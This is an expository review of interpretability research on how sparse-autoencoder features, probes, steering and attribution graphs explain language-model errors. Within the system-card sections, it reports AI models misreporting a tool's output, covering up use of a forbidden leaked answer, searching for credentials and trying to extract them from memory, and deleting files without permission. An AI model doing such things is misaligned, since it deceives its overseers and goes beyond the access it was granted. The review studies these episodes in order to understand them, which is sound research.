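The coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues found to be active on "coffin" also affects the output in a way that fits the word's spelling better than the feature's label. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginning of a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. Without intervention, the model wrote about a coffin. When they steered the feature strongly in the negative direction, the model wrote "casket" instead, which avoids the word but keeps the idea. This intervention was extreme, because a steering coefficient of −20 in their set-up changes the feature's contribution to −19 times its usual value.

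Their comparison case, a coffee feature in an earlier layer, did much better. It was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily over four groups of sentences written to be progressively closer to coffee. Amplifying it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose these features as examples and did not measure how common each kind is. But the two features have nearly the same label, and only the tests show that one responds to a meaning and the other to a string of letters. For a contradiction feature, comparable tests would include words like "contract" and "contraband", and contradictions stated in plain words.

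Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on a large scale in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They studied reasoning features, but selected them the way researchers often select features for conflict, by comparing two sets of texts and keeping the features whose activity differs most. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into ordinary web text and measured how much its activity rose. They used Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. If a feature averages 2 on the original texts and 6 on the altered ones, with a spread of 4, then $d$ is 1.

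Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. This count is generous because it includes small effects ($d$ of 0.2 or more) and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. For the three models in the main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects ($d$ of 0.8 or more). Even so, a few words such as "wait" or "let" often activated a supposed reasoning feature in text that contained no reasoning.

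Ma and colleagues examined 248 features that had passed this test. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature responded to and write two types of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that activated the feature above half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that kept the meaning but brought the feature's activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", regardless of what followed.

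The failure of all 248 features is less damning than it sounds, because a feature that tracks reasoning in most texts could still fail. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature to find counterexamples and could stop after finding three of each type. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features. The result matters more for someone explaining a single error, who can't tell from a feature's label whether it is tracking reasoning in that case.

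They also offer a theoretical reason to expect such features. Suppose the activation on a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, with an average squared length of 1 spread over $k-1$ other directions. In this idealised setting, an SAE's penalty $\lambda$ reduces the strength along every direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue keeps 0.75 of its strength. If the rest is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength along each is only 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.25, so nearly all of it disappears. The share of its squared length that survives is at most

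$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

which comes to 1.4% in this example. The model leaves out how SAEs are actually trained, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their tests. If it is roughly right, it should apply to contradictions too. They take endlessly many forms, while the words people use to point them out are few, so an SAE could easily keep the words and lose the contradictions.

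### Contradictions within a text

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for a signal of contradiction that doesn't depend on such words. Lee took 17 cases from philosophy and logic and wrote each in a standard wording and three rewordings, plus a control on the same topic that made sense. For example, one contradiction describes an object that is completely red and not red at the same time, and its control describes an object that is red on one side and not red on the other. Gemma 3 4B had to classify all 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

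The model did this poorly, choosing the expected label for 47 statements and calling 58 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent controls. Its activations were more informative. A probe trained on the residual stream just before the answer separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5) at layer 18. Lee kept each case and its rewordings together when splitting the data, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a reworded statement from its training data. Classifiers that used only the statement's words, letter sequences or length scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

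This is decent evidence that Gemma represents something about coherence beyond vocabulary. But as Lee points out, every coherent statement was also a control. Anything else that sets the controls apart, such as being more ordinary sentences, could have helped the probe.

The evidence for individual features is much weaker. The two candidates for contradiction at layer 12 were active on nearly every statement, including coherent ones, and only the strength of their activity varied. The most selective candidate for paradox was active on about three of the 32 paradoxes and on no other statements. Lee used the same 85 statements to choose the candidates and to describe their behaviour. The activity of several candidates mostly followed the overall length of the activation vector. Lee did not test any interventions, so it remains unknown whether the model's classification depends on the probe's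 direction or on any of the features.

### Detecting a conflict and choosing a side

A text can also contradict what the model has memorised, and the model then has to follow one or the other. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) gave models questions together with a passage that either supported or contradicted their memorised answer. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, probes could tell the two cases apart just before the answer, best in the middle layers and less well in later ones.

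To study how the model chooses between sources, Zhao and colleagues kept only the contradictory passages and divided them by whether the model gave the passage's answer or the memorised one. Even a perfect conflict detector could not tell these groups apart, because both contain conflicts. *Detection* and *decision* are therefore separate properties by definition, although one feature could still carry some information about both. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), a preliminary study for the same project, also found a signal in the middle layers that a conflict exists. The choice of source correlated with a difference in skewness, which is how lopsided the values in the residual stream are.

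The same kind of conflict can lead to opposite choices. In Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), *That's Deprecated!*, Llama 3 8B was given a false statement about a country's capital and then had to name the capital. It kept its own answer 99% of the time. When the false statement was about who had won an Olympic event, it adopted the false answer 77% of the time. Bae and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each kind of fact appears in training data. Something other than detecting the conflict, probably the strength of the memory, therefore has a large influence on which answer the model gives.

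They also trained probes to predict which source the model would follow. These worked well within a domain, but probes trained on factual questions and tested on programming tasks mostly scored near chance (50%). The exception was the 8B model, where accuracy peaked at 80.65%. This is the best result from many layers in three models, so it calls for some caution, but a signal that transfers may be emerging in larger models.

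Several groups have changed the choice by steering. Zhao and colleagues selected features whose activity carried the most information about which source the model followed. To make the model use its memory, they subtract the features typical of following the passage and add those typical of following memory:

$$h' = h + \alpha\left(-g(z^-) + g(z^+)\right)$$

Here $g$ is the SAE's decoder, $z^-$ is the activity to remove, and $z^+$ is the activity to add. The edit never removes more of a feature than is there, or adds more than the feature's average on answers from memory, although $\alpha$ can then scale the whole edit up. Without steering, three models gave the memorised answer to 22–27% of the questions in one dataset. The method controlled the choice about 10% better than earlier ways of editing activations, and for Gemma 2 9B it used less than 0.05% of the features in the layers it edited.

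But the features that best predict the choice are often poor at changing it. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered such features one at a time. Most had little effect, and a few had more effect alone than the whole set together. At layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, the most effective feature ranked well below the top by association with the choice. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong features activate weak ones, which then correlate with the choice without contributing much to it. They therefore steered each feature, recorded which others became more active, and kept the features that many others activated. In Gemma 2 9B, steering only eight features chosen this way worked better than steering large sets. However, they set the steering strengths as multiples of each feature's largest recorded value, so the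 results show how the choice can be controlled but give little evidence of what decides it in an ordinary run.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a conflict detector as a control. It studied three models that reason at length about images and text, and distinguished conflicts present in the input from conflicts that become active in the reasoning. Of the inputs with a conflict, 78–90% led to an active one. Linear probes identified active conflicts with an AUC of 93–99%, where 50% is chance. But a language model had labelled the active conflicts by reading what the models wrote, so the probes may partly have picked up on wording.

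Tang and colleagues then used the probe during generation to favour next tokens that it associated with no conflict. The measured rate of active conflict in one model fell from 10% to 2% on inputs where image and text disagreed. The method helped the models follow the more reliable source, but attempts to push them towards the other source mostly failed or made things worse. They conclude that the probe mainly suppresses conflict and does little to enforce a choice of source.

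This work makes it unlikely that detecting a conflict and deciding how to respond are the same process in these models, but it doesn't show that the two are independent. Nearly all the interventions are forms of steering, and it is still unclear how much a model's choice depends on detecting a conflict when it isn't being steered.

### When the detector checks the wrong thing

In the arithmetic problems, a conflict detector does affect the verdict, and it leads to errors because of what it compares. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked four small models whether solutions like Jane's were valid. When a solution contained one wrong number, average accuracy ranged from about 60% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 99% for the version of that model specialised in mathematics.

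The researchers traced which connections between components mattered for the verdict and found several attention heads in the lower and middle layers that they call consistency heads. One of these, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum's result when the two digits are the same. If one of the two numbers is wrong, attention between the differing digits is low. If both are wrong in the same way, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", attention is high for both digits, as it is for a correct solution.

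If the verdict depends on these heads, the models should accept solutions whose errors agree with each other, and they did. Accuracy for Qwen-2.5-1.5B dropped to 12%, mostly because it called wrong solutions valid. Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the output of six consistency heads with the output the same heads produced on a solution in which only the sum was wrong. After this change, the model detected many more of the errors. Replacing six randomly chosen heads, as a control, did not have this effect.

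All four models could do the arithmetic, predicting the right result 100% of the time when they reached the equation. But probes found the right result only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had already compared the stated numbers. To test whether this order was the problem, the researchers copied the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of "16", where the model is about to predict the second digit and its late layers contain the correct one, 3. They added it to layer 1 at the next digit, where the text has a 6. Accuracy on solutions with matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and detection of single errors declined only slightly.

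That repair is very artificial, since no prompt would put a layer-22 vector into layer 1. It shows that the model could use the correct result if it were available earlier. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the order of the layers causes the mistakes in normal use. The evidence about the heads is better, because their replacement values came from a closely matched solution. All of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and from sums of two single-digit numbers.

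A label such as "numerical inconsistency" would suit these heads, and they help produce the verdict. But they detect no inconsistency in the solutions the model gets wrong, so a search for conflict signals that are unusually active during the error would miss them.

### Features that help to correct an error

Some features that are active around an error help to correct it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found 26 of these in Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model to explain everyday tasks, such as adding fractions, while steering it towards an unrelated subject at every token. In one answer about probability, the steering made it write about standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better, though imperfect, explanation. The researchers knew what caused the error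 because they had introduced it through steering.

Such restarts occurred in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The models tested did not restart in any of 7,892 answers without steering. To find features involved in correction, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's activity on answers paired with the right question to its activity on the same answers shuffled among other questions.

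Some of the 26 features this produced have labels that suit the task, such as "Expressions of dismay or realizing mistakes", while others have labels about document formatting or the acknowledgements in academic papers. On average, eighteen were more active on mismatched answers and eight on matched ones, though several differences were close to zero. The researchers concluded only that the set as a whole contributes to correction, and decided not to call the features off-topic detectors.

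Setting all 26 features to zero had a modest effect. McKenzie and colleagues compared this with the effect of removing random sets of 26 features matched for how often and how strongly they are active.

| | First-attempt score (of 100) | Answers with a restart | Answers that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 26.3 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 features removed | 27.4 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, random features removed | 27.1 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

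Removing the features did not improve the first attempts more than the random control did, so the features did not make those attempts bad. It reduced the number of corrections by about a quarter. A check on 20 new questions gave similar results, but it had only about 240 answers per condition and too few successful corrections to settle much. Successful corrections fell from about 12 answers to 9 with all 26 features removed, and to 8 or 7 with only part of the set removed.

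The features were 4.4 times as active while the model was off topic as they were in answers that needed no correction. This difference can be explained without assuming that the features monitor the model's internal state and detect the steering, because reading off-topic text is clearly enough to make the model restart its answer. In a prefix control, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers as the start of its own answer, with the steering off. The model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the same questions under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because it left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early.

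Reading its own text does not fully explain what the model does after correcting itself. Under continued steering, its average relevance score was 54.5 after its own correction, 30.4 after an equally long piece of on-topic text written without steering, and 8.7 with neither. The wording of the correction may be a stronger reminder of the question, or the correction may engage other mechanisms, possibly including the 26 features.

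A researcher who saw only the activations would find that features labeled as being about mistakes and uncertainty were highly active in the middle of a bad answer. If the researcher blamed these features for the answer and switched them off, the bad first attempt would stay the same, and the model would no longer make some of its corrections.

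## Why did Claude misreport a tool's result?

Features labelled as deception led Anthropic to ask whether its own model had lied. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes automated tests in which the model sometimes misreported a tool's result when that result was wrong or surprising, usually giving the expected result instead. In the example Anthropic examined, a tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and the model said the tool had returned 491. The output is an error only because it misstates what the tool returned.

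*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers had rigged the tool. The model was told in its system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, that users could not see tool outputs for security reasons, but that it should report results accurately. The model did not mention any conflict between the two numbers.

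An initial look at the activations found features related to bugs and deception. The model had also misreported something the user could not see, which made deception a plausible explanation. To investigate whether the model intended to deceive, Anthropic computed an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The graph suggested that two conflicting answers influenced the reply. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. An "ends in 91" feature was active in the user's message, because the model had worked out an answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its reply, attention drew on both places but more strongly on the user's message, and the model reported 491.

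The deception and mistake features were active on tokens after the model had written 491. On the token after the number, an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's activations in words) described a deceptive response. However, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* found that such tools did not help to predict which changes would alter a behaviour. Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, and it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concluded that the model had reused its earlier answer and only afterwards registered its report as misleading.

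### Building an attribution graph

This conclusion depends heavily on the graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They build a separate graph for each output token they want to explain.

They start with a replacement model. A single unit in a feedforward block usually responds to many unrelated things, so they train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks using features that are mostly inactive. An SAE rebuilds the vector it is given, while a transcoder takes a block's input and predicts the block's output. Its features can therefore stand in for steps of the computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and all later ones:

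$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the activity of the features at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the feedforward block at layer $\ell$. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

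A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time cannot explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it to the prompt they are studying. At every layer and token, they add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one, and the denominators in the model's rescaling steps. The adjusted version reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, but it may still behave differently from the original after an edit.

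With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another becomes a simple product. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between them, including those through the frozen attention. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

Suppose each number in the tool case is a single token. The "ends in 91" feature has an activity of 6 and a weight of 0.5 to the logit of 491, so it adds 3.0 to that logit. The "ends in 92" feature has an activity of 8 and a weight of 0.25 to the logit of 492, so it adds 2.0 to that logit. The less active feature has the larger effect because attention passes on more of it.

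Besides active features, the graph contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens, and the reconstruction errors that the researchers added back, called error nodes. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no label and no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace a cause back past them. In one example, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not tell what triggered the refusal.

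Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The researchers make all edge weights positive and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. They then sum the strengths of all paths, of any length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If one feature supplies 0.4 of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 0.5 of a logit's input, the path through both has a strength of 0.2. Keeping only the nodes and edges that most influence the output typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which people sort into groups by hand. The published picture of the 491 case, which shows two competing features, is a schematic of a graph like this.

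The graphs for Opus 4.6 use a later version of the method, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). In this version, the features describe the residual stream, and the model's own feedforward blocks stay in place. The edges are now estimated from gradients. Because feedforward blocks don't respond in proportion to their input, an edge may poorly predict the effect of removing a feature entirely.

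### What the graph leaves out

The basic method takes the attention pattern as given. In the example with made-up numbers, 491 wins because the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, but the graph doesn't explain why attention favoured the earlier answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made some of their graphs essentially useless. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model identified B as the right option.

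This gap also makes it harder to tell whether the misreport was intentional. Suppose a feature for concealment was active just before the model wrote the number, and its only effect was to shift attention from the tool's result to the earlier answer. A graph with frozen attention would show two number features competing and no sign of concealment, just as it would for an innocent mix-up.

Kamath and colleagues developed a way to fill the gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on a product of the vector at the token that is looking and the vector at the token it looks at. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

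$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $i$ runs over the features at the first token and $j$ over those at the second, $v$ is a feature's direction, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. In the question about the war, the important heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B. The researchers weakened this feature on B and added it to other options to check that it affected the model's choice.

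The method still doesn't automatically explain why a head attended less to the alternatives. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives them 73% and 27% of the attention. Raising the second score to 3 would reverse these shares without any change to the first score. An explanation of the 491 case would therefore have to account for both the earlier answer's score and the tool result's lower score. The published accounts report that attention to the earlier answer was stronger, but not which features made it stronger.

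Graphs also normally include only active features. If something suppressed a feature that would have prompted the model to point out the conflict, the graph would not show this. Even a perfect account of why the model wrote 491 would not explain why it didn't mention 492.

### Whether anyone tested the explanation

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat its edges as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In their tests, a graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. When they made the same edits in the original model and in the adjusted replacement, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further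 layers. The graphs are therefore useful guides, but any particular edge could be wrong.

Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59 through separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. To test this, the researchers set the features for the final 6 of 36 to the negative of their usual values, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. But reversing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 = 12 would suggest. The test supports the separate paths but doesn't fully explain what happens when one of them fails.

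Researchers could test the 491 case similarly, by suppressing the "ends in 91" feature in the user's message and seeing whether the model then reports 492. Neither Anthropic's system card nor the later account by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues includes such an intervention on this episode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer an attribution graph as validation of what their description tool suggested, but the graph is itself an estimate based on gradients. It has the same two competing features as the graph in the card, so the two publications probably contain only one piece of evidence between them.

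Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene in other cases. In one, they edited a written description of what Opus 4.6 was planning at the end of a line of verse, converted the edit into a steering direction, and got the model to rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time. For the tool report, it is still more likely that the model reused its earlier answer than that it was deceptive, because the features needed for reuse were active in the right places. But nobody has published a test showing that the report depended on those features.

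### Computing 24 and writing 48

The Opus 4.6 card describes another error, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. While calculating the area of a triangle during training, the model repeatedly reached the correct answer, 24, in its reasoning but kept writing 48 when it stated the answer. It commented on the slip several times, sometimes in capitals, and then gave 48 as its final answer.

The label used to reward answers to this problem was wrong, so the model had earned more reward for 48 than for 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels. An attribution graph traced the output "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle applied at a token in the problem statement described a classic geometry question with a standard answer of 48. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer,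 which then competed with its reasoning.

This error has a similar explanation to the tool report. In both cases, the model gives a number that it represented while reading the question instead of one that appears later in the text. The earlier number happened to be right in the tool case and wrong in this one.

In this case there is also evidence from outside the network, because Anthropic knew the label was wrong. But again it reports no intervention, such as suppressing "say 48" in the problem statement to see whether the model then answers 24. Wrong labels also don't explain all thrashing. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes it in other situations, including over variable names in code, and Anthropic now suspects that memorised sequences in general can cause it. This doesn't undermine the account of the triangle problem, where the label is known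 to have been wrong.

A feature for panic and anxiety was also active during thrashing, and it would be easy to build an explanation around it. But it was active on many other long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active, for relevant reasons, in about 0.5% of training episodes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic puts thrashing at around 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies roughly 0.03% for the older model. Even if the panic feature was active every time Opus 4.6 thrashed, thrashing would account for only about 7% of the episodes in which it was active:

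$$\frac{0.033\%}{0.5\%} \approx 0.07$$

These figures are rough, so the true share could be a few times higher or lower. Either way, the feature isn't specific to the error. A feature for frustration was similarly active in some cases of thrashing and in ordinary difficulty, such as an attempt at an integral that kept leading back to $I = I$.

### What timing can settle

A feature that first becomes active after an output is produced cannot have caused it. This rules out any feature first active on "491" itself, because a model uses its activations at one token to produce the next, so it produced "491" from its activations at the token before the number.

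| Where a feature is active | Example | Could it have affected the choice of 491? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | "Ends in 91" | Yes |
| The tool's result | "Ends in 92" | Yes |
| The token just before the number | The imagined concealment feature | Yes |
| The number itself | Deception, in the later account's descriptions | No |
| The tokens after the number | Deception and mistakes, in the system card | No |

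If the model splits the number into two tokens, such as "49" and "1", a feature active on the first could still affect the second.

The rule excludes only the late activity. The same features, or similar ones, might also have been active earlier in a layer that nobody examined. Anthropic's SAE for Opus 4.6 covered only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their tool's descriptions mentioned deception at the misreported answer but not at the tokens before it. This makes a plan to deceive unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because such descriptions can be incomplete.

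Features that become active too late to cause an error may still affect what the model writes next. In an episode from the Mythos Preview card, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. According to Anthropic, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked value and widened the stated margin of error to look less suspicious. These features could have contributed to the cover-up, but Anthropic reports no intervention to show whether they did.

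A similar question remains open for thrashing. Anthropic derived emotion directions from stories about characters feeling each emotion, then averaged the directions' activity over 40 examples from Mythos Preview. Stubbornness and outrage rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and fell when it recovered. The average does not show whether these emotions contributed to the thrashing. If the rise began only after the first wrong answer, they could not have caused that answer, but they might have helped to keep the loop going.

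A feature that is active before an output may have caused it, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. The "ends in 92" feature was active before the answer, and the model still wrote 491. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, and one replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. A feature for Russia was already active near the beginning of the message, before the word "vodka". This feature may have led to the Russian reply, or training may have produced both the feature's activity and the reply.

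Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian, so the word "vodka" was not necessary for that reply. They later found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. This is a good explanation of where the habit came from. We still don't know whether the reply also depended on the Russia feature, because they changed the prompt and not the feature.

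### Steering features that mark an action as wrong

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did change such features directly. The model had to fix a bug and submit the code with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials it needed. After the user insisted that it had done this before, it searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model suggested using low-level tools to read the memory, so its timing did not rule it out as a cause.

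Anthropic steered an earlier version of the model with this feature, in both directions and at every token, and had it continue the session many times. Steering in either direction reduced the search for credentials, whereas amplifying the feature should have increased it if the feature simply drove that behaviour. Weakening the feature led the model to try to complete the task by ordinary means, without considering a search for credentials. Strengthening it often made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more common, and stronger steering then reduced it by causing refusals. These refusals appeared well before the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent.

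Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. Suppose a model misbehaves if it thinks of the action and doesn't refuse to take it. The following invented figures show how the two effects could combine.

| Feature strength | Thinks of the action | Refuses, having thought of it | Misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 10% | 0% | 10% |
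| Unchanged | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Moderately strengthened | 80% | 15% | 68% |
| Greatly strengthened | 90% | 80% | 18% |

To support the claim that the feature carries a negative connotation, Anthropic compared its direction with those of many emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, with hatred, disgust and rage at the top. But the similarity for these three was only 0.13, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This overlap doesn't show that the negative connotation caused the refusals.

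These results make it hard to say simply that the feature caused or prevented the search. The weakening test is more relevant to the original episode, and it suggests that the feature's normal activity helped cause the search. But Anthropic subtracted the same vector at every token, including those where the feature was inactive, so the test did not cleanly remove the feature and may have pushed the model into states it never reaches on its own. Under Che and Li's empirical contract, the test is evidence of control, while a claim of use would need the feature's value from a matched session in which the model behaved well.

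Another set of tests in the same card comes closer to this standard. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut them off just before that point. It then steered the model as it continued them. Steering towards calm emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as caution and perfectionism, had the opposite effects.

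Anthropic also compared sessions without steering. Positive emotions were more active, and negative emotions and careful traits less active, just before destructive actions than just before the model paused to think in otherwise similar sessions. These differences matched the direction of the steering effects. This is better causal evidence than Anthropic published for either Opus 4.6 case. However, Anthropic reported no steering test with changes as small as the natural differences, so it is unclear how many of the destructive actions these differences explain.

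## Can a feature that predicts errors play no part in causing them?

The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small predicted failures well, but removing it repaired none of them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found it by running the model on a few hundred prompts, sorting the results into failures and successes, and listing the features whose activity differed most between the two groups. A feature on this list could be a cause of the failures, but it could equally reflect any other difference between the groups.

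### Naming who received something

The prompts come from the indirect-object task, which Wang and colleagues introduced. Each sentence names two people and then mentions one of them again as the giver, so the next word should be the recipient, like Mary in the sentence about the drink. Dropping the name that appears twice and writing the other one solves the task.

Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by comparing its logits for the two names. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and its average lead was 3.56. A lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to other words.

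GPT-2 small succeeded on 239 of 300 sentences (79.7%) by Moghadasi and Ghaderi's stricter standard, which accepts only the right name as the first word. Since the model rarely prefers the wrong name, many of the 61 failures may not involve a mix-up of names.

The paper doesn't report what the model wrote instead. In the sentences about keys, it may have written "the", because "gave the keys to" continues naturally with "the car" or "the house". A model that writes "the" there fails the test without mixing up the people in the sentence. This is a guess, but anyone could check it against the predictions that Moghadasi and Ghaderi released.

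### A feature that stands in for a word

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used an SAE with 24,576 features at layer 8. For each sentence they averaged each feature's activity over the last three tokens, then compared failures with successes using Cohen's $d$. The keys feature averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its $d$ of 2.93 was the largest, and 104 other features had an absolute $d$ above 0.8.

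The explanation is the phrase "the keys", which appears in 45 of the sentences. The model failed on 42 of these and succeeded on 3, and the feature was active on exactly the same numbers of failures and successes. The feature therefore seems to have been active on every sentence with this phrase and on none of the other 19 failures.

The feature may not even have been active where the model chose its answer. In a sentence that ends "gave the keys to", the last three tokens include "keys", so activity on that word alone would produce a high average.

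One can work out how well a mere detector of the word "keys" would predict failure. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. For a signal that is either on or off, it depends only on how often the signal is on in each group:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \frac{42}{61} - \frac{3}{239}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.689 - 0.013}{2} = 0.838$$

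Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 0.839 for the feature. Knowing how active the feature was adds almost nothing to knowing whether the sentence contains the word.

A classifier that used the 768 raw values of the residual stream, without any SAE, did even better, at 0.929. One that used the top 100 SAE features reached 0.927, so the SAE provided a label for the signal but did not improve prediction. Classifiers that used the top five or top ten features did no better than the top feature alone, which suggests that all ten respond to the same word.

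When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sentences with different random seeds, the keys feature came first in only one run of five, and three other features came first in the other four. In the original run, those three had a $d$ of 2.90, 2.89 and 2.78, so a slightly different set of sentences could easily reorder them. The changes in rank show that naming only the top feature in an audit means choosing almost arbitrarily among features with nearly equal values of $d$. They don't suggest that the features are unreliable signs of the word "keys".

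The list of candidates also depends on the random seed used to train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A second SAE for GPT-2 small might divide up the same signal differently, and its labels might suggest a different explanation.

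Without the keys sentences, 255 sentences remained, of which 19 were failures. Only five features passed the significance test, compared with 146 before, and the largest $d$ was about 1.4. Real differences are hard to detect with so few failures, but nothing suggests that interference from a single feature explains GPT-2 small's failures in general.

### What removing the feature leaves open

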